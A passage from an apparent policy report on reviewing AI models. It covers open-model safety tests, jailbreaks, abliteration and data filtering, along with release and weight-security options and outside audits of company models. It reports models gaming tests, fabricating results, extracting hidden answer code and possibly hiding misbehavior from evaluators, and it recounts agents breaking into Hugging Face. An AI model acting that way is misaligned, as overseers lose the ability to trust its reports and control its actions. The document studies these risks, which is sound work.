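### Whether journals are too slow

R1's paper took about eight months from preprint to publication. Epoch AI finds that the median model to top its capabilities index stays there for seven weeks. At that rate, the top model would change about five times during a review that long. A company that waited for *Nature* to publish its paper before releasing a model would be releasing an outdated one.

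DeepSeek released R1 without waiting for peer review, and people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face by the time the paper appeared. If a referee had discovered a serious danger, DeepSeek could have warned users but couldn't have recalled those copies.

Reviewing a model after release is still scientifically worthwhile, because researchers who build on its methods need to know whether those methods work, even if the model is no longer the best. Sun said in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. R1 itself also remained useful, and Sun and her colleagues found that it was among the best models at balancing ability and cost on a set of scientific tasks.

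Conferences can be quicker. EleutherAI released Pythia in April 2023, and the paper appeared at ICML that July. But conference reviewers usually have only a few weeks to review several papers, so they have little time to run experiments.

Continuous public review, as practiced by Marin, is faster still because outsiders can object while the model is training, but developers can ignore them. CRFM notes that someone asked on DeepSeek's public GitHub page for the name of its web crawler and got no answer. A journal editor has more leverage, but only if they press for an answer. DeepSeek still hadn't disclosed the crawler's name when CRFM graded the company after the *Nature* paper.

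A university could combine the two approaches by asking a journal to review its plan before training starts. Some journals in psychology and other fields already do this with registered reports. They review the question and methods first, then agree to publish the results whatever they are. For a language model, referees could approve the data documentation, the safety tests and the criteria for passing while the team prepares its machines. They could also arrange their own tests during training, which took less than three months for Marin. After that, they would only need to check the results and any changes to the plan, which might take weeks instead of months. Companies would probably refuse to show their plans to outside experts so early, but a fully open project has little reason to keep its plans secret.

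## Testing safety claims on an openly built model and deciding what to release

Referees who approve a safety test in advance must first ask what access it needs. Anyone who can prompt a model can test how it responds. Testing other safety claims requires the weights, and sometimes the training data and checkpoints too.

### What each kind of claim requires

A claim that a model refuses dangerous requests is about its outputs. Testers send such requests and count the harmful answers, but even a perfect score leaves room for failures. If a model fails at a rate of p, its chance of refusing n independent requests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test can't reasonably rule out:

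$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand refusals in a row are therefore compatible with three harmful answers per thousand dangerous requests.

That calculation applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and attackers look for wording that gets past a model's refusals. Xu and colleagues tested the smaller Apertus 1.5 model on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It complied with 1.3% of direct requests but 31.5% of requests placed inside human-written jailbreaks. Testers can also search a model's outputs for problems nobody has listed. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built SURF to do this using only the model's replies. It is designed to find accidental habits from post-training, such as rejecting true facts when a question comes in a particular format.

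Testers need a model's weights to check a claim that its safeguards will last after someone downloads it, because they have to try removing the safeguards. They can do this through abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and deletes it, or by training the model further on harmful text. The weights also let testers see the probabilities behind an answer. Most methods of estimating a model's confidence in a medical diagnosis rely on these probabilities, according to Michaelov and colleagues.

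Testing claims about where a behavior came from, or whether a model learned something dangerous, requires the training data and often checkpoints. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Xu and colleagues report 53.5% for the smaller Apertus model and 45.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, even though Qwen is far better at math. Alibaba may have removed hazardous text from the training data, or post-training may have suppressed hazardous knowledge. Which one happened matters because suppressed knowledge is usually easy to restore. Outsiders could train Qwen on related text and see how quickly its score rose, but they would need the original data to be sure.

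### Models that never learned the material

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), an experiment by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, is the best demonstration of what full openness allows. The researchers trained several models from scratch on data filtered to remove hazardous biology, and an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data. Nobody outside a company can make this comparison with that company's model.

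They had Llama 3.3 70B extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strict filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage of training. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and cleared nearly half of them. This review used less than 1% as much computation as training.

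Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so by the rule used earlier, one run took

$$6\times(6.9\times10^{9})\times(5.5\times10^{11})\approx2.3\times10^{22}$$

The experiment would take about 14,000 GPU-hours at the speed a Stanford team reached on its H100s, or $64,000 at list price. A well-equipped university could repeat it.

The result was hard to measure because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test in which they present the options separately and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test but kept their general abilities.

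The team then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, to try to teach them what they had missed. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred training steps, but the filtered models still scored poorly after 10,000. An attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which would cost roughly $150 at the H100 price. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how the models would hold up against an attacker with a larger budget. For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts how a model processes harmful text. That safeguard quickly stopped working even when the extra training text was harmless.

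Filtered models could still use a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt to answer questions about biological threats. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defense held up against further training combined with an abstract. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right text could read it themselves. That is less reassuring for a frontier system, which might find and combine dozens of papers that a novice wouldn't understand. The tests also measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what making a weapon would take.

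Some companies say they also filter their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none gives precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked. The published experiment gives reviewers a reason to ask for those details and a way to check them.

### Tracing a behavior to its source

Other researchers have used Ai2's Olmo models to find out why a finished model behaves as it does. Much of this work concerns preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked preferred and the other rejected.

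Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, studied a case in which this training made OLMo 2 comply with some harmful requests. To find the cause, they compared the model's internal activity on the two responses in each training pair and recorded the difference as a list of numbers, a. They made a similar list, b, for test prompts, and ranked the training pairs by

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

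This measure is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A high score suggests that a pair pushed the model toward the behavior but doesn't prove it, so the researchers also changed the data and retrained the model. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an account of the same case by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that removing the flagged pairs significantly reduced the behavior.

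Goodfire later found a similar problem in Olmo 3. Ai2 (2026) reports that preference training improved the model's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction or as hypothetical. Part of the cause was a set of training pairs whose preferred response encouraged compliance. Goodfire's method also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, which nobody would have thought to test for. This change is harmless, but a fixed list of safety tests would miss a dangerous one just as easily. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its model, and it gives no figure for how much Goodfire's corrections helped.

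Finding the responsible data doesn't always fix the problem. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee looked for habits Olmo had picked up in fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users their feelings are valid. They removed the examples that seemed most responsible and retrained the model. Most habits hardly changed, though refusal was an exception. This fits Goodfire's success, since both of its cases involved refusing harmful requests. Habits of style may be spread so thinly across the data that no small set of examples accounts for them.

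The Apertus team met a similar limit when they tried to find out why Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another company made it. They checked the post-training data carefully and found no example that would teach it to do so, which ruled out the obvious cause but did not reveal the real one. Xu and colleagues suspect that text written by other models carries such traits in subtler ways.

Openness can also help researchers find ignorance behind a confident answer. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes a study led by Kaijie Mo at the University of Texas at Austin. Many drug names have an ending, such as "-olol", that shows the type of drug. The team replaced parts of real drug names with invented ones and checked whether Olmo 3's answers changed. For 51–59% of the drugs, the model answered much the same for a made-up name as for the real one, and for another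 12–18% it seemed to rely on the ending. The team then searched the training data and found that the model relied more on the ending when a drug appeared there less often. Someone testing a closed model could also swap the names, but couldn't check how often each drug appeared in the training data.

Tracing a whole ability to its training data is more ambitious. In a study described in Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data and estimated how much each sampled document had affected the model's answers on four benchmarks. Literature and everyday conversation had an unusually large effect on answers to questions about people's feelings and intentions. When they made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its score on those questions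 fell further than when it unlearned random ones. This approach might one day identify the documents behind a dangerous ability, including ones a keyword filter would miss, but nobody has shown that in these studies.

### What Apertus tested before release

The Apertus team had to assume that someone would remove its model's refusals, so it also tested abliterated copies of every version it considered releasing. Any serious danger could block the release. The team tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and the model refused questions about weapons less often in Serbian.

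With its refusals removed, Apertus 1.5 wrote realistic-looking weapon recipes. None of the recipes examined was enough on its own for someone to build the weapon at home, and none went beyond what is already on the web. But the test excluded making biological weapons, because that takes specialized equipment, and nuclear weapons, because the parts are so hard to obtain. Xu and colleagues say tests for these weapons matter for frontier models but are not a main concern for a model of this size. An academic team with a frontier-level model would have to run them.

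Three outside bodies got early access to the model. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested its use for cyberattacks. A Swiss defense research center, the Cyber-Defence Campus, assessed its overall risk, and the federal Spiez Laboratory examined its knowledge of weapons. Orange Cyberdefense found the model of limited use to attackers, well behind other common open-weight models. It also produced output in a fixed format too unreliably to automate an attack. Xu and colleagues give no separate findings from the Spiez Laboratory.

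A month before the release, about 50 engineers and other experts from another 15 organizations checked whether the models were ready to use. One of the organizations, OnPrem.ai, noticed that the larger model sometimes requested a tool and then invented the tool's result. A faulty setting caused this, and the Apertus team corrected it. An invented result can be as harmful as a dangerous answer if a business acts on it.

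Even this project hasn't published its detailed criteria for misuse tests, because they could help people with bad intentions, but it offers the review report on request. This is a reasonable compromise, and a journal could ask its referees to read such a report in confidence, as long as they could also run their own tests.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main protection against misuse is the model's limited capability. A public model that matched frontier systems would not have that protection.

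### Do the findings hold for larger models?

By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 took about 22,000 times as much computation as training each model in the filtering experiment, so the experiment's findings may not hold at Grok 4's scale.

Some results do hold over smaller ranges of model size. O'Brien and colleagues describe another team's proof of concept for filtering with models of up to 500 million parameters, so the basic idea has worked across a 14-fold difference in size. The table compares how often the two Apertus models refused prompts after each stage of post-training. The prompts come from a test of requests that sound harmful but are meant to be harmless. Some do deserve a refusal, so the changes in refusal rate mean more than the rates themselves.

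| After this stage | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 24.7% |
| Preference training | 79.0% | 67.6% |

A researcher who had studied only the smaller model would have correctly concluded that preference training caused most of the increase in the larger model, but would have underestimated the effect of reinforcement learning.

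There is also evidence that findings don't always transfer. Michaelov and colleagues note that a model's internal workings and performance can change abruptly with more training data, even when the new text resembles the old. Methods can also fail to transfer between models of the same size. A probe that detects made-up answers from a model's internal activity worked on Llama 3.1 8B but at first failed on the Apertus model of the same size, whose internal values grow about a hundredfold toward its later layers. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on false biology, a technique that had worked in an earlier demonstration by Anthropic, it gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised their filtered models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests.

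Small models therefore seem most useful for discovering how something can go wrong and developing a test that someone with access to a frontier system can then run on it. Small models are much less useful for showing that a danger is absent, since a weak model may be safe only because it can't do the dangerous task.

Families of models help because they show whether an effect grows or shrinks with size. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a family of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The models share a design and training recipe, so researchers can attribute differences between them to size with more confidence. But a trend across a tenfold range is weak evidence of how a model thousands of times larger would behave.

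A larger academic model would narrow the gap, but controlled experiments multiply the cost. Repeating the filtering experiment with models like Marin's 535-billion-parameter one would take at least two full training runs, one with the filter and one without. At the earlier estimate of $13.6 million per run, two runs would cost about $27 million. At Grok 4's size, they would cost $2.4 billion or more.

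### Deciding what to release

There is a strong case for releasing everything about today's fully open models. They are weaker than open-weight models that anyone can already download, so keeping them secret would protect almost nobody. Goodfire and the university teams needed the models' data and checkpoints to do the studies above. Hospitals and public agencies can use downloadable models without sending their data to a company, and no company can withdraw a downloaded model halfway through a study. Researchers also need open models to study how to protect open-weight models.

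AISI estimated in 2026 that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If a university released the weights of a model that matched the best closed systems, attackers would get those abilities four to seven months sooner than they would from existing open-weight models. They could remove its refusals cheaply, and the university couldn't recall the copies or monitor their use. Defenders would get the same abilities, but they would need time to fix the flaws the model finds and get everyone to install the fixes.

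The university has several options besides immediate release.

| Option | What reviewers can check | What reviewers lose | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everything | Nothing | None |
| Delayed release of weights | Data and code at once, weights later | Early tests of the weights | Gives defenders time to prepare |
| Gated download | Everything, once approved | Access for anyone the developer rejects | Small, since one user can leak a copy |
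| Secure machine | Data and code, plus tests of the weights that the host allows | Their own copy and freedom from the host | Large, if the security works |

Apertus uses a light version of the gated download. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the model, and the team can then send them updates, which is useful if someone discovers a fault. But the model's license lets anyone pass on copies, so the gate does little to prevent misuse.

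If a project released its data and code but withheld the weights, reviewers could still search the data for test questions, check the filters and train smaller versions. An attacker who wanted the full model would have to pay for the whole training run, which would be more than $1 billion for a model the size of Grok 4. Some data would need more care. If it included tasks that teach a model to attack software, anyone could train an existing open-weight model on them for far less money. Publishing a filter also makes the documents it removes easier to find, though these may already be public.

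During the delay, reviewers could run their tests on the university's own secure computers, including attempts to train away safeguards, and leave with only the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, described earlier, already lets researchers study models' internal activity remotely. The main drawback is that reviewers would be less independent, since the host can turn people away or watch what they are testing. A journal or public agency could reduce this problem by choosing the reviewers and guaranteeing each a set amount of computing time.

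For a parity model, the best plan seems to be to publish the data and code immediately, give reviewers secure access to the weights, and release the weights some months later. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, then after a seven-month delay attackers could probably already download a model about as good at them. But the lag might be longer for biology, and it could grow if other developers stopped releasing weights. The university would therefore need to repeat its tests before the planned release and be willing to postpone it.

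### Keeping the weights secret

None of this works if someone steals the weights first. The larger Apertus model takes up 132 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and would take less than two minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At two bytes per parameter, Marin's 535-billion-parameter model would take up about 1.07 terabytes. If the university limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying it would take

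$$\frac{1.07\times10^{12}}{10^{6}}\approx1.07\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 12 days, which gives staff a chance to notice. A university would find that limit hard to impose on a shared supercomputer, where other scientists move large datasets every day. It would probably need a separate machine, or at least an isolated part of one, and a different system for downloading training data. While the Apertus team was collecting images from the web, its requests repeatedly set off security alarms at the supercomputing center, and internet providers blacklisted an address that other projects shared.

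The team would also have to limit who can access the weights, which would be hard with as many people and as much turnover as Apertus has. Whenever someone left, the team would have to cancel their access and check that no copies remained. Fully open projects also save many checkpoints, and the late ones would need as much protection as the final model. Sending the weights to 15 organizations for outside testing would create 15 more places to steal them from, which is harmless a month before a public release but risky if the model is meant to stay secret.

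Background checks and locked rooms would change how a university group works, especially one that relies on students and visitors from many countries. They would also add costs that the earlier budgets leave out. A university unwilling to accept these measures could still build large models, as long as it stopped before they became too capable for it to be comfortable releasing them.

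## Independent review of the models that companies build

A university that doesn't want to guard dangerous model weights could examine the models that companies build instead of building its own. Its findings would apply directly to the systems people use, so it wouldn't have to extrapolate from small models to large ones. But the company owns the model and the evidence, so it decides who can examine them and often has a say in what those researchers publish.

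### What a system card covers

A system card is a developer's report of its own tests on a model it releases. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, whose stronger version is called Sol, includes some unflattering results. The trade publication R&D World quotes OpenAI as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

At least two outside groups also tested Sol. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, lists its assessment in *Scheming research*. Apollo looked for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of the model's own), and compared Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. METR tried to measure how long a task Sol could complete. A system card covers more than deception and long tasks, so readers still have to check who tested each claim.

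Companies disclose some information about their models only in general terms. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card, which describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who agreed to share it, and data Anthropic generated. The description does not name any datasets.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside help. Some groups run their own tests, some review OpenAI's methods, and some individual experts try the model on problems from their own field. The review of methods is the closest to journal peer review. Before releasing its open-weight model GPT-OSS, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outsiders could have repeated such a large experiment, so outside reviewers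 spent several weeks examining the methods and results. OpenAI changed some of its tests in response and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. The exchange was useful, but no editor could delay the release until OpenAI's answers were good enough.

### Who gets in, and on what terms

Early outside testing was informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's statement that it had tried out evaluations with Anthropic and OpenAI but had no formal arrangement with guaranteed access.

 

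Reviewers have since been given access to much more. For a pilot in 2025, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers from Anthropic and interviewed key employees. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports arguing that the danger from its models is low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a review of the February 2026 report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

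The terms still differ between reviews, even for the same reviewer. METR (2026) tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the resulting post. In October, three METR researchers reviewed a chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that they relied on the internal report alone, and that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. A larger METR team then studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

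OpenAI has since agreed to let outside assessors work on its premises. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one such project, which studies whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another, in which the non-profit will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior.

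| Review | Team and time | Main access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Before release | Final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic | 3 authors | Internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic | 4 researchers, 11 weeks | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact, and METR could say so |
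| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints, code and data | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can redact, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Talking to staff is one of the main advantages of working inside a company, but Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

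In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots and objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

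### How long a task can Sol complete?

METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then estimated the length of task that Sol completes half the time, called its time horizon. A curve of this kind has the form

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half.

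Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden shortcuts. On one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
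| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At the doubling time of 5.5 months used earlier for closed models, the choice of scoring rule shifts the estimate by about two years of progress. The longest tasks largely determine where the curve falls to one half, and METR had no data for several of them after it excluded the cheating attempts.

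METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside judgment on one of the most serious risks therefore relied partly on the company's own results. But METR also showed that the measurement was fragile. If OpenAI had run the same test and published only the 11.3-hour figure, it would have followed the standard method, and readers would have had no reason to doubt the number.

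METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had caught incidents during internal use and told METR about them, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behavior too. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays a TechCrunch report on tests by the start-up Gray Swan. In those tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring system in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. A low rate could mean either that training removed the behavior or that the model has become better at recognizing tests. METR argues that ruling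 out the second explanation requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which people testing a public model don't have.

### A government evaluation

Governments can test models too. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each ran its own tests, and their report covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

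FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model answered biology questions worse than human experts, but sometimes beat them when it could use specialist software. It completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. When jailbroken, it gave answers that its safeguards should have prevented.

These scores are too old to describe current models, but the arrangement is still instructive. The institutes, rather than Anthropic, chose the models for comparison, which were the model's predecessor and two OpenAI models. They tested the model before its release on 22 October but published the results four weeks after it, on 19 November. The tests were voluntary, so Anthropic could have released the model without them, and the weakness in its safeguards did not prevent its release.

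### Laws and pledges in December 2026

Few reviewers have a legal right to enter an AI company. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, but only from 2028. Two California bills would regulate the auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. A developer that can choose its certifier might well prefer a lenient one. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) reported that access for groups like METR still depended on company policies.

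The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers and fine them, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The strictest duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The first Apertus model is below that threshold, but a public model the size of Inkling would be slightly above it, so its builders would probably have the same duties as a company.

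The most prominent commitment in the United States is voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further in September, promising to embed evaluators with much the same access as employees.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. In October, it gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model design as still off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions. Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio,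 a non-profit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The access is useful but falls short of what chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and the choice of assessors, but says OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits on Apollo's access might prevent it from reaching a definitive finding.

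Courts may get evidence that embedded evaluators can't, because they can order a company to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits are slow, however, and usually begin after something has gone wrong.

### Free access for academics

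Most academics who use closed models do so as ordinary customers. In July 2026, OpenAI launched a program that gives selected researchers free use of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, then its strongest public model. It planned to start with 10,000 people that summer and reach 100,000 through 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists*. An equivalent subscription costs $200 a month, so a year's access for 100,000 people would cost $240 million at retail prices. That is twice the compute budget estimated earlier for delayed parity, though OpenAI presumably spends much less to provide the service.

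The researchers can use the model but not inspect its weights. They get the ordinary product, whereas METR tested a version without guardrails and read the model's raw reasoning. Safety researchers in the program therefore still face the limits on testing closed models described earlier. Critics quoted by IBTimes UK suspect that OpenAI wants scientists to become dependent on its tools before the free period ends.

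For some research, using the model is enough. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Other mathematicians could check the counterexample without knowing anything about the model, and it was widely accepted within a day. A safety claim is about the model itself, so outsiders can't check it separately from the model.

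Hammersley worries more that only a few people, mostly inside the companies, have access to the best models and the computing power to use them fully. Free subscriptions to a public model don't give others that access.

### The case for outside review

A company has a stake in its own test results, so its staff may sincerely favor the convenient reading of an unclear result. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic also sets that threshold, and the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an update to the threshold for automated AI research. There may be good reasons to revise a threshold, but someone outside the company should examine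 them.

Reviewers have interests and assumptions too. Mother Jones observes that a small circle of non-profits dominates AI safety and worries mainly about existential risk. These groups may notice some dangers sooner than others. This is a reason to have several kinds of reviewer, including academics with no stake in the debate over existential risk, rather than leave the judgment to the company.

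Outsiders can also reduce selective reporting by asking for what a company left out. After its first review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to change the public version. But a company can still be selective about what it lets reviewers see, which matters most when the danger arises before the final model exists. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development.

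Public trust is the hardest benefit to demonstrate. METR's November assessment found that AI development at Anthropic, judged by scores on well-defined tests, was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how large the effect was. Having METR's word as well as Anthropic's is an improvement, but readers still can't check the reasoning themselves.

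### The case against it

Anthropic said it made those redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. That concern is fair even apart from Anthropic's profits, because publishing methods for faster AI research could make the problem worse. The usual compromise is to give the full evidence to a smaller audience. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A public agency would be a better recipient, since the committee belongs to the organization under review.

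Adding reviewers also gives attackers more people to steal secrets from. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Having reviewers work on the company's own machines reduces this risk, but it also lets the company watch them.

Delay is a serious problem for reviews of individual models. METR's team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, while a model typically leads Epoch AI's index for seven weeks. Reviewers can avoid this problem by starting during training or by assessing the company instead of each release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took the second approach, covering the participating companies' strongest internal models and how the companies monitored them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly.

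Another objection is that there are too few qualified people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that they would struggle to read all the internal documents while also designing their own tests. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident supports him. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged that the agents' judgment was much worse than a person's. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest because its parent organization is suing OpenAI. Krell wants the number of reviewers to grow with the models' capability. Universities could train them,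 and researchers who have built an open model would already know where to look for problems.

Reviewers may also hesitate to criticize a company whose cooperation they need. METR takes no payment for risk assessments but accepts free access and computing credits from companies. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says payment never depends on the result. Some reviewers have closer ties to the companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while the two companies run a joint business group. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is the company's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

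Public funding would mean reviewers no longer relied on the company for payment, but they would still rely on it for access. Changing that probably requires a law that lets someone other than the company choose the reviewers.

The last objection is that a weak review may be worse than none if people mistake it for a guarantee. METR wrote that nobody should treat its evaluation of Sol as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked some of its conclusions. Apollo and Transluce have negotiated the right to publish the conditions they worked under and explain how these affected their findings. This helps careful readers, but a company can still advertise that independent experts examined its model, and most people will never read the conditions.

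These objections support giving reviewers more time, staff and legal protection, but none seems strong enough to justify leaving companies to check their own models.

### Cost and evidence compared with building

Apollo's pilot takes six people four months, or two person-years. If each person costs $500,000 a year including overheads, the pilot costs about $1 million, less than a tenth of the estimated list price of Marin's largest pretraining run. The company under review normally provides the model and the computing for tests, which would otherwise add to the cost.

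A lasting organization costs more. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That would cover the compute for roughly three to six research-threshold models by the earlier estimates, but only about 60% of the compute for one attempt at delayed parity and 3% of the lowest estimate for parity.

| | Reviewing a company's model | Building a fully open model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to products in use | Direct | Indirect, unless the model is similar enough |
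| Who can repeat the work | Often only the approved reviewers | Anyone with enough computing |
| Changing the training data and retraining | Only with the company's help | Possible for any group that can afford it |
| Control over publication | Often shared with the company | Entirely with the researchers |

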